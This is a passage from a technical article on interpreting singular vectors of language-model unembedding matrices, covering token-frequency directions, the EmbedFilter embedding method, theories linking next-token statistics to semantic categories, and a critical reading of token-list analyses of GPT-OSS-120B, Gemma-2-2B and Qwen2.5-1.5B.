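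If every row drifted by the same amount and did not otherwise differ along that direction, all tokens would have the same entry in u_0, as they do in the four-token example. Real rows drift by different amounts. In the same experiment, the correlation between row length and token frequency was −0.66 under Adam and +0.77 under Coupled Adam, so under Adam the rarer tokens tended to have longer rows. (In OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues saw length rise with frequency before it fell. Both results can hold, because a correlation with raw frequency depends mostly on the few very common tokens, where the OLMo curve also falls.)

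### Frequency in the model's predictions

The task itself also requires the rows to differ by frequency, whichever optimiser the developer chooses. Averaged over many texts, a good model must predict "the" about as often as it occurs. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derive what this means for the matrix. If h̄ is the average hidden state and α_t is the average probability of token t, then

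log α_t ≈ w_t · h̄ − B,

where B is nearly the same for every token. The derivation replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which is accurate when a token's logits do not vary much between contexts. A row's component along h̄ therefore largely determines how common the model expects the token to be. If one token is a million times as common as another, their average logits must differ by about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8.

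Frequency can also rank above topics by singular value because it concerns every token. Suppose 50,000 rows each have a component of 1 or −1 along a frequency direction. The squares of these components add up to 50,000. A topic that involves only 500 of those tokens would need a component of 10 in each of their rows to reach the same total.

The first detailed evidence on token frequency came from GPT-2's final LayerNorm, which adds the same learned vector b to every hidden state and so adds a fixed amount, w_t · b, to each token's logit. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 small these amounts follow word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Removing b raised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text from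 0.14 to 0.83. In GPT-2 medium the divergence rose to 0.34, and in the two largest versions only to 0.17.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers raised the correlation with word frequency in those abstracts from 0.38 to 0.62. Halving b in GPT-2 large made word sequences in generated text more diverse and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 12.7 to 12.9. Removing b from GPT-2 small raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9.

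Kobayashi and colleagues did not compute an SVD, and models with RMSNorm have no such vector b. In those models, the average hidden state must carry the frequency information. It may do so even when a learned bias could carry that information instead. When Wang added a learned bias for each token to a 50-million-parameter version of the recurrent model, the average state became only 6% shorter.

Cho and colleagues ran 8,192 Wikipedia passages through four models and used linear regression to predict each token's log output probability, log α_t, from its row of the unembedding matrix. The regression explained 89% of the variance in GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, 86% in Pythia-2.8B and 88% in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model. It explained almost none when they replaced the probabilities with random numbers. A good fit is expected because logits are linear in the rows. The more informative result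 for the SVD is that only the top few principal components correlated strongly with output probability, although this was less clear in GPT-2 XL.

They also tested whether editing a token's row changes its probability. For ten randomly chosen tokens in each of three models, they shifted the row along the direction from the regression, aiming to multiply or divide the token's average probability by up to 20. The resulting probability was typically off target by a factor of 1.2 in GPT-2, 1.4 in GPT-J and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL, compared with a factor of 3 without any edit. The edits had a similar effect on text from books, which the regression had not used. Such edits work only if hidden states have a fairly steady component along the frequency direction in all kinds of contexts.

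The frequency direction appears early in training. Cho and colleagues estimated token frequencies from 14.3 billion tokens of Pythia's training text and repeated the regression on saved versions of the models. After very few training steps, the rows already predicted log frequency well, even though the weights had not yet moved noticeably toward their final values. The fit was slightly better in larger models, but it emerged at about the same time as in smaller ones.

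### EmbedFilter: removing both ends of the ranking

The studies from 2023 and 2024 located frequency information in the last step of prediction, and the later work on optimisers explains much of the large drift along the same direction. EmbedFilter, a 2026 method, addresses a problem that frequency information causes when developers use a language model's final hidden states as text embeddings, which are vectors whose similarity should reflect similarity of meaning. If all the embeddings share a large component that encodes only token frequency, unrelated texts look alike.

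Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, first multiplied such embeddings by the unembedding matrix. For a passage about the logit lens, the top tokens from Llama-3.1-8B were "the", a comma, "a", a quotation mark, "in" and "that". To find the directions responsible, they constructed an "average token", the hidden state whose logits come closest to the log frequencies of all tokens. They estimated these frequencies, p̂, from the open RedPajama corpus, because the models' own training data is not public. In terms of the SVD, the average token is

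ĥ = Σ_i (u_i · log p̂) v_i / σ_i.

One experiment removed right singular vectors from ĥ one at a time and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. Removing v_i changes the logit of token j by (u_i · log p̂) u_i[j]. The singular value cancels, so a direction can have a large effect whether its singular value is large or small.

The changes were greatest for the largest and smallest singular values. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the logits of rare and randomly chosen tokens were much less sensitive to these directions. However, part of the peak at the largest singular values may not reflect frequency differences. All log frequencies are negative and the method does not centre W, so a vector whose entries mostly have the same sign would score high even if it only shifted all logits together.

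EmbedFilter removes the right singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum and keeps those in the middle. It needs no training. A filtered embedding can be written as one coordinate per remaining vector, which shortens it without changing any distance between filtered embeddings. Wu and colleagues tested embeddings at one half, one quarter and one eighth of the original size on 49 datasets from the MTEB benchmark, which covers tasks such as search, clustering and classification. They obtained the embeddings with two existing methods. PromptEOL asks the model to sum up the text in one word, and ECHO repeats the text and uses the hidden states from the second copy.

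| Model and method | Unfiltered, full size | Half size | Quarter size | Eighth size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PromptEOL | 50.07 | 54.57 | 53.47 | 51.43 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ECHO | 46.03 | 52.55 | 51.50 | 49.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PromptEOL | 55.13 | 56.79 | 56.78 | 56.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECHO | 53.52 | 57.70 | 57.32 | 56.61 |
| Mistral-7B, PromptEOL | 49.47 | 51.50 | 52.26 | 52.35 |
| Mistral-7B, ECHO | 53.21 | 56.10 | 56.25 | 55.82 |

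The average score rose in every case, even when Llama's embeddings shrank from 4,096 numbers to 512. The largest gain, 6.5 points for Qwen with ECHO, came mostly from search and from judging whether two texts are similar. Classification benefited less, and it got worse in all six setups when the embeddings were cut to one eighth of their original size.

Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the directions with the smallest singular values. With Qwen and PromptEOL, removing only the half with the smallest values raised the average from 50.07 to 53.19, while removing only the half with the largest lowered it to 47.53. Removing some of each gave the best result, 54.57, and keeping a random half of the original coordinates gave 49.27. For Mistral, the researchers shifted the kept range to begin at vector 128, so most of the removed directions were also at the low end.

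No experiment removed v_0 alone, so the scores do not show how much the leading vector contributes to the problem. The upper half of the ranking also contains directions necessary for the embeddings. Still, choosing which half to remove based on the measured effect on frequent tokens gave a score of 54.19, almost as good as removing both ends. This result supports the connection with frequency.

### What centring removes

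Centring removes the shift that all rows share and leaves the differences between them. Suppose four tokens, from most to least common, have components of −1, −2, −5 and −6 along the frequency direction. The average is −3.5, so centring changes them to 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The sum of squares falls from 66 to 17, and the singular value falls with it, but the order of the tokens and the gaps between them stay the same.

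Centring can therefore shrink σ_0 considerably while u_0 still sorts tokens by frequency. The results of Cho and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. They used principal component analysis, which is an SVD of the centred matrix, and the components that followed output probability were among the largest. If the frequency differences are small compared with other differences between rows, u_0 can reflect another pattern after centring.

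Centring also does not remove a separate effect of Adam, which Kar shows can give rare tokens less probability than their frequency in the training text warrants. Right after a rare token occurs, Adam's estimate of its gradient size is high, which weakens the updates to its row that raise its probability. During the long gap before the token occurs again, the estimate decays and the updates that lower its probability get stronger. In a small language model trained on artificial data, tokens that occurred in fewer than about one batch in 20 typically received a fifteenth of the probability they should have. Setting Adam to average over a longer period nearly eliminated the error.

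The error depends on how often a token appears per batch. With the shorter averaging period and 4 million tokens per batch, the error would become large only for tokens that appear less than about once in every 80 million tokens. Kar did not test large language models.

### Telling a frequency direction from a theme

If the top-ranked tokens are commas, "the" and "and", the direction could reflect either grammar or frequency. Printing the tokens at both ends of the vector and a sample from the middle helps to distinguish the two. If the direction reflects grammar, rare function words such as "albeit" and "whereas" should also rank high. If it reflects frequency, common nouns such as "time" and "people" should come soon after "the", and the other end should contain rare strings with no shared subject.

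The rank correlation between log token frequency and the entries of u_0 is a more reliable test than reading the lists. The frequencies come from counting tokens in a large body of text, using the model's own tokenizer. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter. Running the same calculation for the next few dozen vectors shows whether u_0 stands out or several vectors share the frequency information.

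Token frequencies should be counted on text that resembles the model's training data, particularly in its mix of languages. If the text is all English, a vector that separates English from Korean will correlate strongly with frequency, because Korean tokens will have counts near zero. Repeating the correlation within each language shows whether the vector tracks frequency or language, since only a frequency direction will still sort the English tokens from common to rare.

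## A small vocabulary with known categories: why singular vectors can carry meaning

Token frequency explains much of the leading singular vector, but not why other vectors group words by meaning. This is easier to study with a dataset whose categories are known in advance. For *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) built such a dataset from sentences about plants and animals. They argue that next-token training pushes the rows of W toward the singular vectors of a matrix that records which words can follow which contexts.

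### Latent semantic analysis

Researchers used SVD to find topics in word counts long before current language models. Latent semantic analysis, a search technique from 1990, starts with a table that has one row per word and one column per document. Each cell is the number of times the word occurs in the document. The left singular vectors of this table are patterns over words, and the right ones are patterns over documents. Two documents that share no words can still be similar under this analysis if other documents use words from both.

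Valle-Lisboa and Mizraji, in *The uncovering of hidden structures by Latent Semantic Analysis*, applied the method to the titles of 25 scientific papers. Five were about Brownian motion, eight about allosteric proteins and twelve about neural networks. After they removed five words that several topics shared, such as "model" and "theory", each topic had its own singular vector, whose entries had the same sign for all titles on that topic and were zero for the rest.

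The main vectors for the three topics were vectors 0, 1 and 4, so keeping only the first three vectors would have lost Brownian motion, the smallest topic. Vectors 2 and 3 ranked above its main vector and described contrasts within the two larger topics. Shuffling the words among the titles destroyed the topics but hardly changed the singular values, so the topics were visible only in the vectors.

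### The data-sparsity matrix

Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace documents with contexts, meaning the text that comes before a token. Their matrix S has one row for each of the N tokens and one column for each distinct context. S[t, j] is 1 if token t follows context j anywhere in the training data, and 0 if it never does. They then subtract the mean of each column:

S̃[t, j] = S[t, j] − n_j / N,

where n_j is the number of different tokens that follow context j. This is the same operation as centring W. They call S̃ the data-sparsity matrix. It ignores how often a token follows a context: once counts as much as a thousand times. Its left singular vectors have one entry per token, like those of W, and its right singular vectors have one entry per context.

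The plants-and-animals sentences all have the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The subjects include dog, cat, eagle, trout, apple and tulip. Vector 0 of S̃ separates the animals from the plants. The matching right singular vector separates the contexts in the same way, with "hunts in groups" on one side and "uses sunlight for food" on the other. (The study's figures differ in which of the two groups has the positive entries.)

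Among the animals, vector 1 separates the mammals, dog and cat, from trout and eagle. Among the contexts, it separates "stays warm-blooded" from "lives in water", but also "grows roots" from "reproduces with pollen". The vector therefore combines a contrast between animals with an unrelated contrast between plants.

A smaller matrix shows how this can happen. Suppose that dog and trout can both follow "The organism that moves is", that oak and tulip can both follow "The organism that lives on sunlight is", and that each word also has one context that no other word can follow. After centring, S̃ has singular values of 1.73, 1 and 1, and these are valid left singular vectors:

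| Word | Vector 0 (σ = 1.73) | Vector 1 (σ = 1) | Vector 2 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| trout | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| oak | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| tulip | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Dog and oak rank highest on vector 1, although they have nothing in common in this data. It would be tidier to have one vector separate dog from trout and another separate oak from tulip. Both choices are correct because vectors 1 and 2 have equal singular values, so any rotation of the two is also a valid SVD. Software may return either version or a mixture. But the signs of vectors 0 and 1 together still identify every word: dog is (+, +), trout (+, −), oak (−, +) and tulip (−, −).

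### Why training would produce these vectors

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) derived the link between S̃ and a trained model in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. Suppose tokens s and t both follow a context, with probabilities p_s and p_t. The training loss is lowest when their logits differ by ln(p_s / p_t), a finite number. A token that never follows the context should have a probability of zero, which softmax reaches only if the gap between that token's logit and those of the possible tokens is infinite. As training continues, the gaps between possible and impossible tokens keep growing, while the gaps among possible tokens settle at finite values.

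The growing part eventually dominates the logits, and it depends only on which tokens can follow which contexts. If U and Σ are the left singular vectors and singular values of this part, then W, rescaled to a fixed overall size, approaches

U Σ^{1/2} R,

where R only rotates the coordinates of the hidden states. S̃ is a good approximation to the growing part. The researchers have a proof for symmetric cases and rely on experiments for the others. If the approximation were exact, W would have the same left singular vectors as S̃, and its singular values would be proportional to the square roots of those of S̃. The order would stay the same, but the gaps would shrink. In the four-word example, the ratio between the first two singular values would fall from 1.73 to 1.32.

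The derivation assumes that the architecture does not restrict which hidden state the model can give each context. It also assumes that hidden states have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens (d ≥ N) and that training continues until the loss is about as low as the data allow. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues met the last two conditions with a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories. Their experiment used a vocabulary of 104 tokens, hidden states with 128 coordinates and about 400 distinct contexts. The cosines between the rows of the model's W looked much like the predicted ones, although the researchers compared the patterns by eye.

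### Why larger singular values come first

The order of learning follows from an older result about simple networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a linear network with two weight matrices that learns the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. They took the SVD of the correlations between items and properties. Starting from small random weights, the network learns each term of this SVD separately, and a term with singular value s takes a time of about

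(τ / s) ln(s / ε),

where ε is the term's initial strength and τ sets the speed of learning. The growth compounds, because each matrix changes at a rate proportional to s and to the current strength of the other matrix. A term with a larger s therefore grows exponentially faster. The network separates animals from plants first, and only later the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. A network with a single weight matrix shows no such order, since all its terms approach their final values at the same relative rate.

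In a language model, the logits are also a product of two matrices, W and the matrix of hidden states. This let Zhao and Thrampoulidis apply the older result after replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error. Term i of S̃ then appears at a time proportional to 1/σ_i. In the four-word example, the split between animals and plants would appear in 58% of the time the other two vectors take. Zhao and Thrampoulidis have no proof for cross-entropy, but the largest singular values of the logits also grew first in their experiment with that loss. A two-layer transformer trained on the plants-and-animals sentences had learned the broad classes by epoch 20. It learned finer ones, such as "lives in water", between epochs 40 and 200.

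A contrast can also have a large singular value because it affects many training examples, even if it doesn't mark a broad category. In another experiment, Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained an image classifier on two common classes with 100 images each and two rare classes with 10 each. Their formulas give a singular value of 3.2 for the contrast between the two common classes, 2.3 for common against rare, and 1 for the contrast between the two rare classes. The network learned to tell the common classes apart first and the rare ones last. In a simplified model of this setup, giving the common examples less weight made all the singular values equal, and the model learned every contrast at the same time. A different mix of training data can therefore change how the contrasts rank.

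### Categories as combinations of signs

Because single vectors often mix contrasts, Zhao and Thrampoulidis define a category by the required sign in each of several vectors. A word belongs to the category if its entries have those signs, and its typicality is the sum of the entries' absolute values. With p vectors, 2^p sign combinations are possible, and each additional vector can split a category in two. In the plants-and-animals data, the sign of vector 0 picks out the animals, adding vector 1 narrows them to mammals, and adding vector 3 narrows the mammals to felines.

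They then tried the method on two small datasets of natural text, one from TinyStories (simple children's stories) and one from WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). Each had 1,000 tokens and 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six tokens. The individual singular vectors of S̃ that they examined had no readable theme, but combining the signs of the first five to seven vectors gave groups such as past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names in the stories, and months, numbers and units in the Wikipedia text.

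In the story data, combining singular vectors narrows the categories. Tokens with positive entries in both vector 0 and vector 1 are verbs. Vector 2 separates past-tense from present-tense verbs, and vector 4 separates "-ing" forms from other present-tense verbs. The same signs also match contexts to kinds of words, so contexts ending in phrases like "want to" and "have to" go with infinitives, and those ending in "was so" or "was very" go with adjectives.

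All these groups come from the data matrix, so they show that the text contains such categories, not that a model has learned them. To study a trained model, the researchers used the left singular vectors of GPT-2's embedding matrix. They again found readable groups from the signs of four to six vectors, and these had more to do with meaning than the mostly grammatical groups from the small datasets.

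Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that only some of the 2^p combinations have a theme, but they present the groups as word clouds and don't report the share that do. They also grouped the words with k-means, a standard clustering method, using the first five or six vectors, and again found past-tense verbs, names and numbers. K-means uses only the distances between words, which stay the same if the chosen vectors are rotated among themselves. The categories therefore seem to belong to the space that the leading vectors span, and the individual vectors that the SVD returns may not be the best directions for reading them.

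A token list with verbs and names at the same end may therefore contain two clear categories that happen to share a sign. Splitting the list by the signs of the tokens' entries in the next few vectors is an easy way to check. This works best if W is centred, so that vector 0 has entries of both signs.

### Probability signatures

The data-sparsity matrix records only whether a token can follow a context. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, study how often tokens occur together. They call such statistics probability signatures. For the unembedding matrix, the important signature of token t is φ_t, the distribution of the tokens that come directly before it. Leaving out some further terms, they find that early in training the row of t changes at a rate of

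r_t Σ_s φ_t[s] e_s,

where r_t is the frequency of t as a next token and e_s is the input embedding of token s. Two tokens that tend to follow the same tokens are therefore pulled in the same direction. For the input embedding matrix, the tokens that come directly afterwards play this role.

Yao and Xu first tested this on addition problems, where they could control the statistics. In small models trained on these problems, the unembedding rows of the answers lined up in numerical order. When the sums wrapped around, as hours do on a clock, the rows of a linear model formed a ring. The cosines between the signatures had the same patterns.

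They then trained 12-layer models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on five parts of the Pile, an open text collection, and compared the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each. Pairs of tokens with similar signatures tended to have similar embeddings, and the match was closest for the most similar pairs. Models with the Llama 2 architecture gave similar results.

In the mathematics part of the Pile, for example, the tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" appear as denominators, usually before "*" or ")", and their input embeddings became very similar. The token "/e" is spelled the same way but never occurs in that text, and its embedding remained different. The model had therefore learned the group from usage rather than spelling.

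Yao and Xu also compared signatures from their five datasets with the tied embedding matrix of the released Qwen2.5-3B. The signatures reproduced its main blocks of similar tokens and the order of the digits 0 to 9. They warn that such estimates may fail for other models, because the result depends on the initial weights and the actual training data. Their analysis leaves out attention, which lets a model use more than the previous token.

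*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) concludes that when a model predicts well, the distance between two token embeddings reflects how different their contexts are. This is guaranteed only for tokens that are frequent enough, so a rare token's position is less reliable evidence of its meaning.

### Categories in the rows of larger models

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, looked for the same broad-to-fine order in Google's Gemma 2B. They started from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, tend to occur near each other in text. For word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from such co-occurrence, they proved that the leading directions of a balanced tree of words separate large branches before small ones. Directions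 that separate branches at the same level have equal singular values, so they can mix, as in the four-word example.

They then took sets of 15 words from WordNet and compared the leading directions of the corresponding Gemma unembedding rows with this prediction. The match was clearly better than when they shuffled the words. In a small example with organisms, all words had nearly the same value along the first direction, the second separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees.

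These directions come from a few chosen rows, though, not from the SVD of the whole matrix. In their main analysis, Nava and Wyart whitened the rows, rescaling the hidden-state space so that the full vocabulary varies equally in every direction and the full matrix's singular values are all equal. The broad-to-fine order within a set of 15 words therefore doesn't depend on how the full matrix's singular vectors are ranked, and it doesn't show that the tokens listed for one of those vectors will share a theme. Their results were similar without whitening.

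He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed the unembedding matrix of Pythia models through training. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from its rows. In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 0.499 (chance level) to 0.874. All 35 categories became recognisable within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. Most made their largest gains between steps 128 and 1,000, so the categories emerged at roughly the same time. The experiment did not test whether categories with larger singular values emerged first. The classifiers also had labelled examples and could combine all the coordinates of a row, whereas a singular vector is a single direction computed without labels.

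### What does not carry over to a large model

The theory assumes d ≥ N, but large models have far more tokens than coordinates, about 70 times as many in gpt-oss-120b. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that such a model keeps the d terms of S̃ with the largest singular values. They saw this in a small synthetic test with three coordinates and squared error, but have not proved it for language models.

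Long contexts are a second problem, because most of them occur only once in the training data. Such a context has a single next token, so it gives no evidence that two tokens can follow the same context. If every context had only one next token and every token followed equally many contexts, all the nonzero singular values of S̃ would be equal and no direction would stand out. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on three artificial languages with exactly one next token per context. Early in training, the hidden states still grouped contexts by shared properties, such as colour and shape in the simplest language. This grouping weakened with more training, and in the simplest language the hidden states for different answers ended up nearly equally far apart. It is unclear how far the early grouping or its later weakening applies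 to large models. The models in the paper were trained on the same examples thousands of times, whereas large models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Real text also contains many short contexts that recur.

The raw matrix also reflects effects that the theory leaves out. Large models stop training well before the gaps between possible and impossible tokens dominate, so the frequencies of possible tokens still matter. Drift from Adam and the normalisation gain also affect the stored weights. Even S̃ may contain some frequency information, because a common word can follow more contexts than a rare one.

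Anyone can compute S̃ for the plants and animals and compare its vectors with those of the trained model. For a large model, S̃ would need a column for every distinct context in trillions of tokens of text, which the developer often has not published, so a reader who finds a theme in one of the model's token lists can't check it against S̃.

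## GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B: token lists read as evidence of training data

Developers rarely publish their training data. In May 2026, Miyashita tried to infer it from the unembedding matrices alone of three open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Miyashita took the token lists as signs of what text each company had collected and how carefully it had filtered it, and concluded that developers should run the same analysis before every release.

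Many of the lists are easy to read, but inferring what the training text contained is harder. Several of Miyashita's conclusions have other explanations that the paper does not rule out.

### Five lines of code and a cluster score

An equivalent version of Miyashita's code is:

```
W = model.lm_head.weight.float()
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(W, full_matrices=False)
for i in range(30):
    ids = U[:, i].topk(20).indices
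    print(i, [tokenizer.decode([t]) for t in ids])
```

The loop prints only one end of each vector, and the software's arbitrary choice of sign determines which. Replacing `U[:, i]` with `-U[:, i]` would print the other end.

In a centred matrix such as Xu's, σ_i² measures how widely the tokens' rows spread along v_i. Miyashita's matrices are not centred, so there it has two parts:

σ_i² = N (μ · v_i)² + Σ_t ((w_t − μ) · v_i)².

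The first part depends only on the average row μ, and it can be large even if all tokens have the same component along v_i. The second part measures how much these components vary across tokens.

To measure how well the tokens in a list belong together, Miyashita introduced the Vocabulary Cluster Score. It is the average cosine between the rows of W for all pairs of tokens in the list. For k tokens,

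VCS = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ_{s<t} cos(w_s, w_t).

A score of 1 means all the rows point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Miyashita acknowledges that the score does not distinguish between similar meaning, a shared script and a shared function, so someone still has to read the tokens.

The average row also affects the score. Suppose each row is the sum of a shared vector and its own individual vector, where all of these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Any two rows then have a cosine of 0.5, so 20 tokens drawn at random would score 0.5. Scores from different models are therefore hard to compare unless each model has a baseline from random lists. Among the first 20 vectors, the median score is 0.39 in Gemma and 0.18 in GPT-OSS, and some of that gap may come from a longer average row in Gemma.

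### GPT-OSS-120B: punctuation, capitals and software terms

The table shows ten of the first 20 vectors of GPT-OSS-120B.

| Vector | Singular value | Cluster score | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.76 | 0.41 | comma, in, and, the, a, to |
| 1 | 11.44 | 0.23 | B, Y, Z, D, J |
| 3 | 8.24 | 0.18 | Including, Multiple, External, Combined |
| 6 | 6.48 | 0.22 | 可, 使用, 相, 在 |
| 7 | 6.36 | 0.25 | INTERNAL, SINGLE, VALID, RESULT |
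| 8 | 6.22 | 0.19 | Instances, Arguments, Dependencies, Errors |
| 9 | 5.99 | 0.34 | _m, _k, _g, _h |
| 13 | 5.42 | 0.23 | .usuario, .estado, .codigo, .tipo |
| 15 | 5.34 | 0.17 | pizzas, cups, cafes, tacos |
| 19 | 5.07 | 0.12 | affiliate, administrator, ecommerce, Etsy |

Miyashita sees an orderly set of functions here, with sentence structure first, then the vocabulary of formal specifications, then software engineering. This reading agrees with OpenAI's published description of the training text as focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge.

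Spelling explains part of the pattern, though. The tokens of vector 7 are all in capitals, those of vector 9 are an underscore followed by one or two letters, and those of vectors 16 and 17 begin with a hyphen. The tokens of vector 8 share a form as well as a subject, since they are capitalised plurals. Vector 2 also has capitalised plurals, such as "Colours", "Batteries" and "Seeds", but few of them come from programming. Since the matrix separates the two groups, vector 8 is probably related to software.

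The subject of a token list may still be weaker evidence about GPT-OSS-120B's training text than it seems. A list can contain only strings in the model's vocabulary, which OpenAI built by adding markers for its chat format to GPT-4o's tokenizer. Any model with the same vocabulary has rows for "Dependencies" and ".usuario", so showing which lists depend on the training data would require comparing several such models trained on different text.

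The cluster score is a poor guide to which lists make sense. Vector 15 has an obvious everyday theme, with pizzas, tacos, scooters and laptops, but its score of 0.17 is close to the 0.13 of vector 5, which mixes Chinese function words with "async", ".cpu" and "/debug". In Gemma, vector 14 is a clear list of adverbs that writers use to comment on their own statements, including "Ironically", "obviously", "needlessly" and the French "malheureusement" (unfortunately). It scores 0.26, lower than the 0.39 of vector 8, which is a jumble of program identifiers and field names from German biographical data.

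It also becomes less certain exactly which tokens belong in a list further down the ranking. For example, vectors 13 and 14 of GPT-OSS have singular values of 5.42 and 5.40. When values are this close, a small change to the matrix, such as folding in the gain, can mix the two vectors and rearrange their lists.

### Gemma-2-2B: old spellings in several lists

Gemma's lists look very different.

| Vector | Singular value | Cluster score | Some of the top tokens |
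|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 409.66 | 0.89 | myſelf, Efq, Monfieur, itſelf, Jefus |
| 1 | 107.16 | 0.38 | quotation marks, tr, di, ver |
| 2 | 92.54 | 0.62 | sauvages, actuels, complètes, automatiques |
| 3 | 74.52 | 0.55 | 1, v, l, 2, j |
| 4 | 61.39 | 0.90 | itſelf, Reſ, Monfieur, myſelf, Jefus |
| 5 | 56.12 | 0.89 | myſelf, purpoſe, houſe, Monfieur, Jefus |
| 6 | 53.73 | 0.75 | closing brackets and semicolons from code |
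| 8 | 45.61 | 0.39 | Personendaten, GEBURTSDATUM, parsedMessage |
| 14 | 35.52 | 0.26 | Ironically, obviously, needlessly |
| 19 | 32.53 | 0.45 | Nacionales, Constitucional, Monfieur |

Miyashita describes Gemma-2-2B as dominated by English spelling from before the nineteenth century. Printers of that period used a long s (ſ) at the beginning and in the middle of words. It looks much like an f, and software that converts scanned pages to text often confuses the two. Lists of Gemma-2-2B tokens on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internal features of language models, include "Reſ", "raiſ" and "Theſe" with a real long s, and "Efq" (Esq.) and "Monfieur" with an f in its place.

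The spellings with f are almost certainly scanning errors, since no printer meant to write "Monfieur". They are good evidence that somebody at Google processed a large amount of scanned old print, because a tokenizer gives a string its own entry only if the string is common in the text used to build the vocabulary. But the vocabulary file alone shows this, so no decomposition is needed. The scanned text was also not necessarily part of Gemma 2's training data, because the model inherited its vocabulary of about 256,000 entries from Google's larger Gemini models, according to *Gemma 2*. The report describes the training data as primarily English and lists web documents, code and science articles among its sources. It does not mention old books, but the list is incomplete.

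The old spellings seem to dominate partly because they appear in several lists. Miyashita's appendix prints 15 tokens for each vector. The lists for vectors 0, 4 and 5 have six tokens in common: the old spellings of "myself" and "itself", "Monfieur", "Jefus", and the fragments "Reſ" and "Anſ". Vectors 0 and 5 share ten tokens. Old spellings also appear in the lists for vectors 16 and 19.

Perpendicular vectors can have the same tokens at the top. The products of their entries must add up to zero over the whole vocabulary, but the other tokens can cancel a positive contribution from a few. Suppose a hundred tokens have almost the same row, with components of 8, 3 and 2 along v_0, v_4 and v_5. If hardly any other token exceeds these values, the same hundred tokens lead all three lists. Gemma's vectors 0, 4 and 5 may therefore reflect one compact group of tokens counted three times, rather than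 three separate subjects.

The label "English" is also too narrow. Vector 10 lists French adjectives and participles such as "supérieurs" and "blessés", along with "enfans", an old spelling of "enfants" (children). In vector 2, "enfans" appears among modern French plurals like "scolaires" and "nationaux".

### Plentiful text or rare tokens

Miyashita takes a high cluster score to mean that the model can select that vocabulary reliably, and reads the leading token lists as evidence of what was common in the training text. But there is good reason to suspect that the old spellings in Gemma's lists were rare in its training text.

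In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of undertrained tokens, Land and Bartolo found words with the long s among the undertrained tokens of the first Gemma models. Gemma 2 uses the same tokenizer but was trained separately, so these tokens are likely, but not certain, to be undertrained in Gemma-2-2B too.

Tokens that rarely occur can end up with nearly parallel rows, because training pushes them all away from the same hidden states. An average cosine of 0.89 corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees, which is very close for words as different as "Majefty", "purpoſe" and "itſelf". If the model had learned how each of these words is used from large amounts of old print, their rows would probably be further apart. They might still share a strong component, because old spellings tend to appear near each other, so we can't tell from the cosine alone which explanation is right.

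The Korean lists in Qwen2.5-1.5B raise the same problem. Miyashita classes them as script clusters and as part of the model's broad multilingual coverage. *Fishing for Magikarp* found rare Korean characters among the undertrained tokens of Qwen1.5, an earlier series. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says the newer models still use Qwen's tokenizer, with the same 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens instead of 3. A compact cluster of Korean characters could therefore mean that the training data contained a lot of Korean text or that these particular characters rarely appeared in it.

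Miyashita also suggests using the scores to design better vocabularies. A developer would train a model, keep the high-scoring tokens, remove the low-scoring ones, and train again with the new tokenizer. In Gemma, this procedure would favour "Efq" and "Monfieur" over "obviously". If the old spellings are undertrained, it would keep some of the least useful tokens. Miyashita has not tested the idea and notes that it would keep tokens regardless of whether they are harmful.

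The leading lists of Gemma and GPT-OSS could be opposite ends of a frequency direction, with Gemma's at the rare end. On Neuronpedia, the two groups are opposite each other in a feature of Gemma-2-2B, which comes from a small network trained to imitate the model's first MLP. The feature most raises the logits of tokens such as "itſelf", "Efq", "myſelf" and "Majefty", and most lowers those of tokens such as "a", "an", "in", "the" and an opening bracket. Another first-layer feature on Neuronpedia has the old spellings at one end and single capital letters such as F, B and K at the other. Single capitals also make up most of vector 1 in GPT-OSS.

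These features are not singular vectors, and two examples from many thousands cannot establish a general pattern. The first feature activates mostly on text unrelated to the old spellings, and an automatic labelling program described it as responding to personal pronouns. The old spellings still appear at one end, as expected if their rows are parallel and long enough to stand out along many directions.

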